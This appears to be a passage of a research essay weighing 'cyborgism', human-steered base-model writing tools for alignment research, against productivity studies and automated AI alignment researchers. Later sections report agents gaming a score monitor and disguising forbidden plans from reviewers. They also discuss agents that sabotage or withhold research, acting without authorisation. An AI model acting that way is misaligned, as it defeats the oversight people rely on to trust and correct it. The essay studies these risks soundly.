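| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
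| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR regards the data as unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so it was hard to tell how long a task had taken.

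METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but doesn't know by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) roughly corrects for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speedup of 20 per cent. The analyst chose assumptions to favour large gains and doesn't present this figure as a best guess.

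Cyborgism would be hard to test because people who have used Loom for a thousand hours are the least likely to agree to work without it. If only indifferent users take part, the study will miss the people the claim is about.

### One company's experience

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found larger gains in the records of 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the project accepts) per engineer within a year.

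The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Much of that rise could have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over the same months. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46.

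The developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the estimate could still be wrong. Two other statistical methods gave an average effect of adoption of only 14 to 18 per cent, and the larger estimate was not statistically significant. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The most interesting result for cyborgism is that the effect grew over time. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted AI and kept rising as they used it more. In one analysis the effect was 1.51 times after three months and 1.99 times after nine. We would expect this growth if practice matters, as janus believes. But the models also improved during those months, and productive developers may have used them more, so He and colleagues treat the link with practice as an association.

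Adoption also raised output more in newer code, by 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. Becker and colleagues studied old, large projects, which may partly explain why they found no gain. It is unclear whether a conceptual researcher's work is more like a new project or an old one. A new theory doesn't have to fit into existing code, but it has to be consistent with many arguments that the researcher carries in memory.

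The change in reviewing illustrates Amdahl's law. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and human reviewers commented on about 21 per cent, down from about 39 per cent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not later have to undo a larger proportion of changes, though this measure would miss subtler damage.

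A company can loosen human review this way because people usually notice when software doesn't work. A flaw in an alignment argument may go unnoticed for years, so researchers can hand less of the checking to a program. In Loom, the human can't hand over the reviewing at all, because they steer by choosing among the passages. The company's developers worked in nearly the opposite way, with AI writing most of the code in about 90 per cent of pull requests by the end. Their gain is therefore poor evidence for the method Kees and janus propose.

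It may be poor evidence for conceptual research under any method. According to *Take 2*, a December 2022 blog post, AI research tools will probably help engineering more than philosophy, and this is also a reason to worry that they will help capabilities research.

### Teams compared with their better half

The studies of programmers compare people who use AI with people who don't. Comparisons with the AI working alone are much less favorable to human-AI teams.

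Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI teams scored 0.23 below the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. Most of the AI systems were older kinds that don't generate text.

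The same researchers have since automated the analysis with AI agents that look for new experiments, extract the numbers and update the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams scored 0.53 standard deviations above humans alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would do better than about 70 per cent of people working alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below either humans alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

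The results varied widely between experiments, and the second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. Still, both analyses show the same general pattern, though they cover different studies and largely different technology.

For cyborgism, it matters whether the human or the AI is better at the task. In alignment research, the human was clearly better than GPT-3. In the 2024 analysis, teams did better than either partner alone when the human was stronger. In the 2026 analysis, teams did much better than humans alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the human was. When the human is stronger, a team that does better than the human also does better than the AI, so the 2026 result weakens the most favourable part of the 2024 analysis.

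As models improve, researchers may reach a point where working with AI improves their work, but the AI would do better still without them. *Cyborg Periods* describes this situation in chess.

In these experiments, the tasks most like generating research ideas are what Vaccaro and colleagues call creation tasks, in which people produce something instead of choosing between options. Humans and AI alone performed about equally well on these tasks. But average quality is a poor measure of research ideas, because useless ideas lower the average even though a researcher can discard them.

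Teams did better, by both comparisons, when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. This supports the design of cyborgism, in which the model produces text and the human sets its direction. However, most experiments divide a task into separate pieces, while Loom users switch roles every paragraph. The researchers also treat the finding as exploratory, because experiments with a division of labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

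### A trial of cyborgism itself

Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether cyborgism improves alignment research. The experiments with programmers and mixed teams make it reasonable to expect some gain from AI on many kinds of work, but they don't support expecting a fivefold or tenfold gain. They also can't show whether Loom is more useful than ordinary chat. If Loom affects between 20 and 40 per cent of a conceptual researcher's work and makes that part two to five times faster, the researcher's overall speed rises by between 11 and 47 per cent. Both of those input ranges are guesses, which a trial could replace with measurements.

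The organizers would first ask researchers to record how they spend their time for a month, to estimate p, the share of their work that a model could affect. Everyone would then practice for forty hours with Loom and forty with a strong chat model, since the company's experience suggests that a test on the first day would miss much of any benefit.

Each researcher would work on four problems of similar difficulty, with the order and the pairing of problems and methods decided at random:

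1. One week without AI.
2. Two weeks without AI.
3. One week with a strong chat model.
4. One week with a base model on Loom.

The organizers can use the second condition to convert scores into a speedup. If a week on Loom produces work as good as two weeks without AI, Loom has doubled the researcher's speed on that kind of problem. The third condition shows whether any benefit comes from Loom or simply from having a language model. The organizers should also have a model attempt every problem alone, so that they can tell whether the human improved on the model's work.

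The organizers should know the answers to some of the problems. They could collect alignment proposals in which somebody has found a serious but unpublished flaw, and count how many researchers find it. For open problems, experienced researchers would have to judge the work without knowing how it was produced. An editor should first rewrite every submission in the same plain style, because judges might otherwise recognize a base model's prose.

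The organizers would choose the problems, so that participants couldn't hold back the ones they preferred to do with AI. They would also have to pay enough to keep enthusiasts from dropping out when assigned to work without Loom.

With about 34 researchers, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two of the methods, if a person's scores on different problems are moderately correlated. The main part of the trial would take each researcher five weeks, or 170 researcher-weeks altogether. That is a lot of time for a small field, though less than dozens of people would spend if they used a method that doesn't help for years.

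Kees most hoped for a few results that nobody would have reached otherwise, and an average could miss them. The judges should therefore compare the best submissions from each method as well as the typical ones, and check again after a year which ideas other researchers have built on.

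## Whether capabilities research would gain as much

Even if a trial showed that Loom makes alignment researchers faster, the same tool might help people build more powerful AI just as much. Kees and janus therefore aim for differential acceleration, or speeding up alignment research by a larger factor than capabilities research. *Cyborgism* says the agenda could do harm if its own researchers turn a simulator into an agent while trying to make it more useful, or if capabilities researchers adopt its tools.

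### From tool to agent

Kees illustrates the slide with a missile. To hit the target more often, an engineer can reshape the missile to reduce turbulence or build a launcher that sets the angle more precisely. The person firing the missile still aims it, but can't correct in advance for unpredictable wind and vibration. So the engineer installs a computer that steers the missile in flight. The missile is now much more useful, and it also pursues a goal in a small way.

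Kees warns that developers can always find a reason to say such a system isn't an agent, for instance that they used no reinforcement learning or that it waits for their approval. If it does what an agent would do, they have probably built an agent in a new way.

The tempting step in cyborgism is to automate the human's choices. Loom users spend much of their time reading, and each choice they make leaves a record. Choosing one of eight passages gives seven pairs of a preferred and a rejected passage, the kind of data used in preference training. Fifty researchers making 100 choices a day for 200 days would produce seven million pairs. A developer could train a model on these to rank the passages, so that a researcher reads only the top three. Later the program could choose by itself whenever one passage ranks far above the rest. Eventually the researcher would only set the topic and approve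 the result, like someone giving orders to a genie.

Kees saw this danger, but in the appendix janus recommends collecting human feedback and training on it, and building custom models from records of how people use them. The post suggests looking for tasks that need less agency, such as comparing a problem with many distant fields at once, but doesn't explain how to use the records without teaching the model to make the choices.

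A program that ranks paragraphs about alignment is far from being able to disempower anyone. The greater risk is that someone would apply the same method to other kinds of decisions. But by late 2026, companies were already training agents directly on long tasks, so they had little need to learn this from Loom. Handing such decisions to a program would do more damage to cyborgism itself, because the human would no longer be the only one steering.

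### How much more alignment has to gain

Kees and janus were most worried about capabilities researchers adopting the tools, and called this the weakest link. A simple model shows how much more the tools would have to help alignment than capabilities.

Suppose that, at present speeds, alignment needs T_A more years of research and dangerous capability needs T_C. If the tools make alignment research a times faster and capabilities research c times faster, these times become T_A/a and T_C/c. Alignment comes first only if T_A/a is smaller than T_C/c, or equivalently

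a/c > T_A/T_C.

The table assumes that T_A is 20 years and T_C is 10.

| Alignment speed-up (a) | Capabilities speed-up (c) | Years to alignment | Years to dangerous capability | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 10 | Capability, by 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 13.3 | 9.1 | Capability, by 4.2 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 6.7 | Capability, by 6.7 years |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 18.2 | 6.7 | Capability, by 11.5 years |
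| 2.5 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.1 | Alignment, by 1.1 years |

In the second row, the tools clearly favour alignment and cut the gap from 10 years to about 4, but dangerous systems still arrive before alignment is solved. Reversing that order would require a/c to be above 2. The smaller gap could still be valuable, since governments would have to hold back dangerous systems for about 4 years instead of 10.

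Equal speed-ups never change the order, because a/c is then 1, but they bring the danger closer, from 10 years away to 6.7 in the third row. That leaves less time for laws and treaties, which no research tool speeds up.

With a = 1.5 and c = 1.1, the tools change the order only if T_A/T_C is between 1 and 1.36. If somebody has very little idea of the true ratio and spreads their belief evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.5 and 8, the chance that the tools would change the order is about 11 per cent.

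The model leaves out several things that could matter more than the exact numbers:

- Some alignment work has to happen in sequence, with each idea building on the last. If tools speed up only the experiments and the writing, a may be close to 1 for the part that decides the date. With c at 1.1, the gap would grow to 10.9 years.
- Alignment researchers may need to study powerful models before they can solve the problem, so faster capabilities research could reduce T_A.
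- AI systems that do AI research could make c grow over time.
- Neither goal has a single finishing date, and partial progress on alignment may prevent some disasters.

### Where language models help most

Kees suggests that tools like Loom, which help people explore ideas in text, might favour alignment research because it is "much wordier" and more philosophical. Kees describes capabilities research as more empirical and mathematical, with a lot of trial and error.

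Kees doesn't rely on this difference and expects most tools to have uses in both fields. The post includes the view that alignment looks so philosophical only because the field is immature, and that good alignment research should eventually look more like capabilities research. Kees also thinks capabilities researchers often succeed by trying things until something works, with little understanding of why, so they might gain a lot from thinking better. Some alignment work, such as research on the internal workings of networks, is already very empirical.

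Quick experiments also make an unreliable tool more useful. If a model suggests twenty changes to a training method and nineteen are bad, a capabilities researcher can test them all and keep the one that works. An alignment researcher with twenty suggested definitions of honesty may have to think about each for days.

This fits the experience that the alignment researcher Abram Demski describes in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024). When a model gave him bad code, he could keep pointing out the problems until the code worked. But when he tried to discuss mathematical and philosophical questions about AI safety, he got "garbage". The models mostly agreed with him and summarized his points back.

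Demski found the contrast puzzling because both tasks involve turning an informal description into a formal one. He thought the models had probably seen far less mathematical philosophy than code, and the philosophy might be harder, but he didn't think either reason fully explained it.

He had no systematic experiments, and most of his experience was with versions of Claude before Claude 3. He also pointed out that models help beginners more than experts, so he might just be a better safety researcher than programmer. His long conversations with chat models are also very different from choosing among continuations on Loom. A commenter asked about giving a base model an alignment paper to continue. Someone replied that they had tried something similar with the opening of a paper they wanted to read, but the model hadn't continued it well enough to be interesting.

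Coding models have become much better since then. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote most of the code in about 90 per cent of proposed changes by April 2026. AI companies can use their own models before anyone else, so they probably rely on AI at least as heavily. Many safety researchers also write code and run experiments, as another commenter told Demski, and they gain from the same models. For their part of the field, a and c may be about equal.

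Conceptual work seems to have gained less. *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* mentions a major AI contribution on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, but argues that models still appear inept at conceptually new work. This is one person's judgement, and people disagree about what counts as a new concept. If Ruthenis is right, the difference Demski noticed persists in newer models than the ones he used.

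Demski responded by proposing that safety efforts prioritize making models help safety research more than capabilities research. He suggested pairing engineers with safety researchers who have their own approach to the problem. The researchers would correct specific passages of a model's output, preview how the model would change, and revise the correction if it had bad side effects. The engineers would have to keep checking that the model helped safety work in particular.

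A commenter objected that people planning data centres or studying reinforcement learning would like such a collaborator too. Demski replied that feedback from safety researchers would mainly improve help with safety research. He admitted that other fields could use the tools for giving feedback. He was more concerned about connecting models to programs that check proofs, because that would improve models' abilities more generally.

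*differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* raises a broader objection, that the bottlenecks in alignment research are also bottlenecks in capabilities research. A model that could tell a deep idea from a merely plausible one would help Demski, but also someone designing a new kind of AI. *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) discusses the worry that "slop", meaning AI work that looks good but isn't, may lead to disaster, and suggests that the two fields may share an interest in reducing it. AI companies also want their models to produce less slop. The improvements that alignment researchers need most may therefore be the hardest to keep out of capabilities research.

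Another commenter asked Demski about tools that multiplied everyone's efforts equally. Since more people work on capabilities, the commenter thought the result would still be bad on balance. Demski agreed with the worry.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Kees lists several ways to keep the tools mainly among alignment researchers. The mildest are to avoid giving public demonstrations or building tools that work well straight away. If these aren't enough, developers could close the code and restrict access. They should also be ready to abandon a direction, or the whole project, if the risk seems too great.

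Kees expects the mild safeguards to become less effective as the tools become more useful. The table illustrates the problem with invented numbers and assumes that every user works 1.5 times as fast. The values a and c are averages over each field.

| Version of the tool | Alignment researchers using it | Capabilities researchers using it | a | c | a/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and public | 60% | 20% | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
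| Awkward and public | 20% | 2% | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Easy but restricted | 60% | 2% | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.29 |

Making the tool awkward to use keeps nearly all capabilities researchers away, but it also drives away so many alignment researchers that the ratio of alignment to capabilities users gets worse. Restricting access works better because it selects users by what they work on rather than by how much trouble they will put up with. However, somebody has to decide who counts as an alignment researcher, and people who learn the method may later move to an AI company.

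Secrecy also makes it harder to find faults and raise money. In *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, a toolmaker points out that it is hard to ask for donations without showing the software. The toolmaker's main argument for openness is that poor interfaces hide how powerful existing models are. Good public tools would reveal this earlier, giving people more time to respond to the danger. The toolmaker also argues that cyborg tools mostly help with reading and writing, and that capabilities researchers already have excellent tools for coding.

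The commenter Tamsin Leake disagreed. She thought that some people who see what AI can do will want to build more of it, and that one sufficiently capable group could cause a catastrophe. Broad access, in her view, would help these people more than it helped those trying to prevent a catastrophe. She accepted that the knowledge would eventually get out, but wanted to delay it. The toolmaker came to agree that open experimentation can lead unpredictably to big advances in AI, and concluded that nobody should release a tool unless it overwhelmingly favours alignment.

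A single group's caution may not achieve much. Kees mentions the unilateralist's curse: when many people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them takes it even if most of the others think it harmful. If twenty developers could each release a similar tool, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging this safe, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one released it. Being ready to stop has a similar weakness, because a developer who stops work on a tool can't take back copies already released.

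### What became of Loom and the community's knowledge

The original Loom was public long before anyone proposed these safeguards. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project to February 2021, two years before the cyborgism post. By April 2024 it had 64 forks, copies that other people can change. socketteer's instructions now also explain how to run Loom with Llama 3 on a user's own computer.

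Later versions were less open. A commenter on *Cyborgism* with access to them wrote that the public version was old and difficult to use, that the newer ones were proprietary or not publicly available, and that interested people should send a message. Conjecture hosted its own version, called Bonsai. But when another reader asked for a demonstration, somebody linked to a video and a playlist. The Obsidian plugin, written by someone else, then gave the public a much easier tool.

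The community shared most of its knowledge freely. Kees and janus invited readers to a Discord server, and *The Compleat Cybornaut* was meant to introduce the subject to people who knew little about language models. This openness helped newcomers learn the method but went against the advice to keep it within the alignment community.

There is no clear evidence that any of this sped up capabilities research, though a company that learned something from Loom might never say so. The best candidate for an effect is chain-of-thought prompting. The toolmaker who changed their mind cited OpenAI's o1, because its training drew on an insight that somebody had found by playing with models about four years earlier. But several heavy users of GPT-3 found the technique independently, and it was widely known before the cyborgism post appeared. The example shows that this kind of exploration can produce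 insights useful for capabilities, but not that cyborgism made o1 arrive sooner.

Defenders can also reply that cyborgism adds little to what AI companies do anyway. One commenter on the post came close to this, saying that people's thinking was already merging with AI and would be worth studying even if nobody built special tools for it. Companies have far more money and staff than the people who made Loom, and strong commercial reasons to build better interfaces. If they would have built something equally good for their own researchers without Loom, then Loom adds almost nothing to c.

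But the same reasoning reduces a, because alignment researchers can use commercial tools too. Cyborgism speeds up alignment only to the extent that Loom and the skills it teaches offer something those tools don't. The reply is also weaker for ideas than for software. A company may have no use for an unstable program with a tree of passages, but if an experienced user discovers a better way to get a model to reason and publishes it, the company can learn the method by reading the post.

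## Comparison with handing alignment research to AI agents

When Kees and janus wrote *Cyborgism*, OpenAI already had a more ambitious plan for speeding up alignment research. It would build AI systems that could do the research, and people would check the results. Progress would then no longer depend on how fast a person can read model-written passages and choose among them.

### The plan to automate alignment research

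*Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described OpenAI's plan to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve all other alignment problems. OpenAI would train AI systems with human feedback, then train them to help people evaluate AI work, and finally train them to do alignment research. It expected its researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing the systems' research, because it believed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. *OpenAI's alignment plans* quotes OpenAI's view that the plan could probably work "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas".

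Jan Leike, one of the plan's three authors, described the goal as a minimum viable product for alignment. In business, the term means the simplest usable version of a product; here it means a system just capable enough to do alignment research better than people can, which should be much easier to align than a superintelligence. In a passage quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, Leike also warned that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment, because alignment experiments mostly resemble ordinary machine learning.

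The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a fuller case for the plan in a 2025 essay. He defines an alignment MVP as AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Anyone who knew how to align a superintelligence could also align a weaker AI researcher, so building an MVP should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly. Building an MVP may also be possible even if aligning a superintelligence is too hard for people alone.

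Carlsmith's main concern is speed. If AI systems greatly accelerate capabilities research while safety work has to wait for slow and scarce humans, he expects the humans to run out of time. This is a good reason not to rely on cyborgism alone, since Amdahl's law limits how much a tool can speed up a person's work.

His plan doesn't require people to leave the research entirely to AI. He calls that step "hand-off", after which humans no longer do anything that matters for the safety or quality of the work. Before hand-off, people could review the research as it comes out and step in only when they find a problem.

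| | Cyborgism | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Where goals enter | The human chooses a direction every paragraph or so | The human sets the task and the measure of success, and the agent chooses most steps |
| What the human has to verify | Each passage, and then the finished idea | The finished research, and whether the agent produced it honestly |
| How the work scales | With the time researchers have for reading | With computing power, until checking becomes the bottleneck |
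| What fails if the model is misaligned | Its text may mislead the researcher | It may sabotage the research, hold back good work or misuse the systems it can reach |

### Whether people can check the work

Checking work is often easier than doing it. Following a mathematical proof, for example, usually takes far less skill than finding one. But critics of Leike's plan replied that alignment lacks the precise definitions that make a proof easy to check. One critic compared alignment with cryptography, and guessed that designing a standard cipher took about a tenth as much effort as learning to recognize a good one.

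Another critic illustrated the problem with hypothetical numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work, a promising proposal picked at random would almost certainly fail, and choosing by appearance couldn't improve the odds. A defender of the plan answered that, by the same argument, human researchers couldn't make progress either, because their proposals also have to look good to somebody. The critic replied that people can observe how they reached an idea, so they can partly trust the process as well as the result.

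Carlsmith similarly distinguishes judging a piece of research from judging the process that produced it. Researchers usually have good reason to believe a colleague is trying to do honest work. They have less reason to believe this about an AI system, so they have to rely more on inspecting its output.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that errors in AI-made alignment research will be harder to catch than human errors, for four reasons:

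- Agents work under pressure to produce results that pass review, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes unlike the human ones that reviewers have learned to look for.
- An AI solution may depend on arguments that no human can evaluate.
- Models that share weights, data and training may all make the same mistake.

A small example shows how strong the first effect could be. If half of an agent's arguments are flawed, and a reviewer accepts every sound argument and 10 per cent of the flawed ones, about 9 per cent of the accepted arguments are flawed. The agent might also reword each rejected argument without fixing it, and submit it up to ten times in total. If a flawed argument has the same 10 per cent chance of acceptance each time, about 65 per cent of the flawed arguments eventually get through, and they make up 39 per cent of those accepted.

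Adding more checkers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three independent checkers each miss a flaw 20 per cent of the time, all three miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases. If the checkers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, that figure could be close to 20 per cent.

Loom users also select text that looks right to them, but they read the argument step by step as it develops.

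### Research that a benchmark can score

By 2026, companies could test the plan on real research. In April, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether its models could help align models like themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment. AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they outperformed human researchers.

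A broader study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known alignment problems to reduce, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, write it up and submit its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the score with the other agents.

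The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covers:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 40 to 70 per cent on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90, 60 and 0 per cent of three gaps would have an arithmetic mean of 50 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't do well by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring the rest.

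For all ten problems, the best-scoring methods improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and on almost every test with Petri, Anthropic's auditing program.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20 per cent.

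Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea and never learned how it scored, while the agents could try something, see the result and improve it. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150, so it is partly luck, because the scores are noisy. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The human participants also may not have been the strongest alignment researchers.

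The agents' cost advantage is clearer. Running the model cost about $4 per hour for each agent, against $150 an hour for a human researcher. Excluding the hardware for training, five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost at most about $960, less than a day's pay for one of the humans.

The study also tested human direction, which makes it relevant to cyborgism. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. However, the human supplied only an opening idea, which the agent could later abandon. People had already chosen the problems and benchmarks, and the study didn't test whether an expert stepping in throughout the search would have improved it.

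The methods also had drawbacks that the score didn't fully capture. Scores for following precise instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The capability check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but not a moderate decline.

A second monitor looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases the agent retested the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

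They also tried a case closer to what an AI company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is impressive given that the method used only about 2,400 training examples. The method still relied on Petri as the standard for aligned behaviour.

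### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to build a full automated AI researcher by March 2028, and hopes it could also work on alignment.

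By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

The agents also needed help. Over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't say how important these interventions were, and a reminder to use the right folder would count the same as a correction that saved the project.

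These figures are OpenAI's own, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. OpenAI warns that writing more code and running more experiments doesn't speed up research by the same factor. The announcement is therefore evidence about well-defined tasks that people chose, and people often corrected the work.

### Two open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without a score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers by other researchers, submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for.

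An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the agent's paper on personalities a 2 and its paper on tabular data a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, though most of the team's collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their first hypotheses also resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

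The agents failed when their hypotheses ran into problems. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The agent studying tabular data rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly on weak evidence, and then argued that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers kept pointing out serious flaws, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

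Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a real dataset to test on, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, and it too failed to produce a new contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself to superintelligence, and they acknowledge this. However, the rejections weren't close, and the team released the reviews so that others could check the judgement.

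These failures fit Kees's view that an agent's behaviour tends to converge. The agents in the study had tools for starting again but rarely used them. A researcher who checked on them after five hours might have sent them back to a better hypothesis. That makes human steering look useful, but it doesn't show that the person should steer a base model.

### The 2023 prediction about agents

*Cyborgism* predicted that automated assistants would be good only for narrow jobs until somebody was close to building an agent that threatened everyone. In 2026, agents did several days of research engineering and searched through hundreds of training methods, which counts against the first half of this prediction unless those jobs are considered narrow. Agents became useful in stages, at some tasks before others. Claude Opus 4.8 found good training methods in Chen's study but couldn't write an acceptable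 paper in Kirgis's.

The second half is harder to judge because nobody knows how far today's agents are from being able to disempower humanity, but useful and dangerous abilities seem to be arriving close together. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. It announced the research intern a month later. That same weekend, its chief scientist called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

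AI agents acted without authorisation in several incidents in 2026. After one of them, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The incidents support Kees and janus's warning, though the harm was far short of disempowerment.

Carlsmith expects any AI capable of causing a loss of control to be capable of excellent alignment research too. People could then probably use such an AI for that research for some time before any loss of control. But they may gain little if that period lasts only a few months or the AI withholds its best work. Evidence from 2026 shows that useful agents can exist before a catastrophe, but not how long that situation will last.

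### Why conceptual research is different

Carlsmith ranks research by how easily people can evaluate it. Tasks where the goal is to improve a number are the easiest, and Chen's study consists of such tasks. Ordinary empirical science is harder, but people have a good record of judging it through experiments. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people can often check it only by thinking about it.

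Deception illustrates the difference. Chen and colleagues define it as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false. An agent can test hundreds of ways to make this rarer. But the definition excludes misleading someone with carefully chosen true statements. Whether it should include that case is a conceptual question that an agent can't settle by getting a higher score.

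A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a forum post about the UK paper, worried about mistakes of this kind in automated research and compared them to accidents in which an autopilot met its specification and still flew the aircraft into the ground. Engineers had measured reliability in many ways, but it took researchers from outside their field to ask whether meeting the specification was the right test of safety. Likewise, more data from inside an automated research programme might never reveal that it is measuring the wrong thing.

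Carlsmith's answer is to automate the empirical work first. AI agents could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, how to detect a model that hides its aims, and how training generalizes. People could then use the results to automate conceptual research more safely. This order is sensible, but it requires deciding which experiments would justify trusting an AI's conceptual arguments, which is itself partly conceptual work.

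The case for close human involvement is strongest where no experiment can answer the question soon. It is much weaker for problems with good benchmarks, where a person choosing every step would probably slow the agents down. Researchers could also stay closely involved without Loom, for example by working through a definition with a colleague or using a chat model to generate objections to each draft.

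### One researcher directing many agents

Many researchers now work somewhere between cyborgism and handing research to AI agents. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. Chen and colleagues recommend that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

A researcher who directs agents this way can meet part of the definition of a cyborg. They use specialized tools, and with long experience they may be good at predicting when an agent will take a shortcut. But Kees's definition also requires that only the human steers. An agent that works for four hours and needs one correction has made many decisions that no human considered. The person running it is closer to a manager than to a cyborg, even if the results are excellent.

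More frequent checks bring the arrangement closer to cyborgism but limit its scale. If a researcher spends ten minutes reviewing each agent every two hours, they can supervise at most 12 agents, which would take all their time. With a check every half hour, the limit is three.

Selection could also work at the level of whole projects. An agent could save its work at each major decision and continue in several directions, and the researcher could choose which version to extend, much as a Loom user chooses a passage. This would give researchers control over the kinds of decisions that went wrong in Kirgis's study without making them read every line of code. The agent would still choose the steps in between, so the method wouldn't satisfy Kees's definition and would still carry the risks of using agents.

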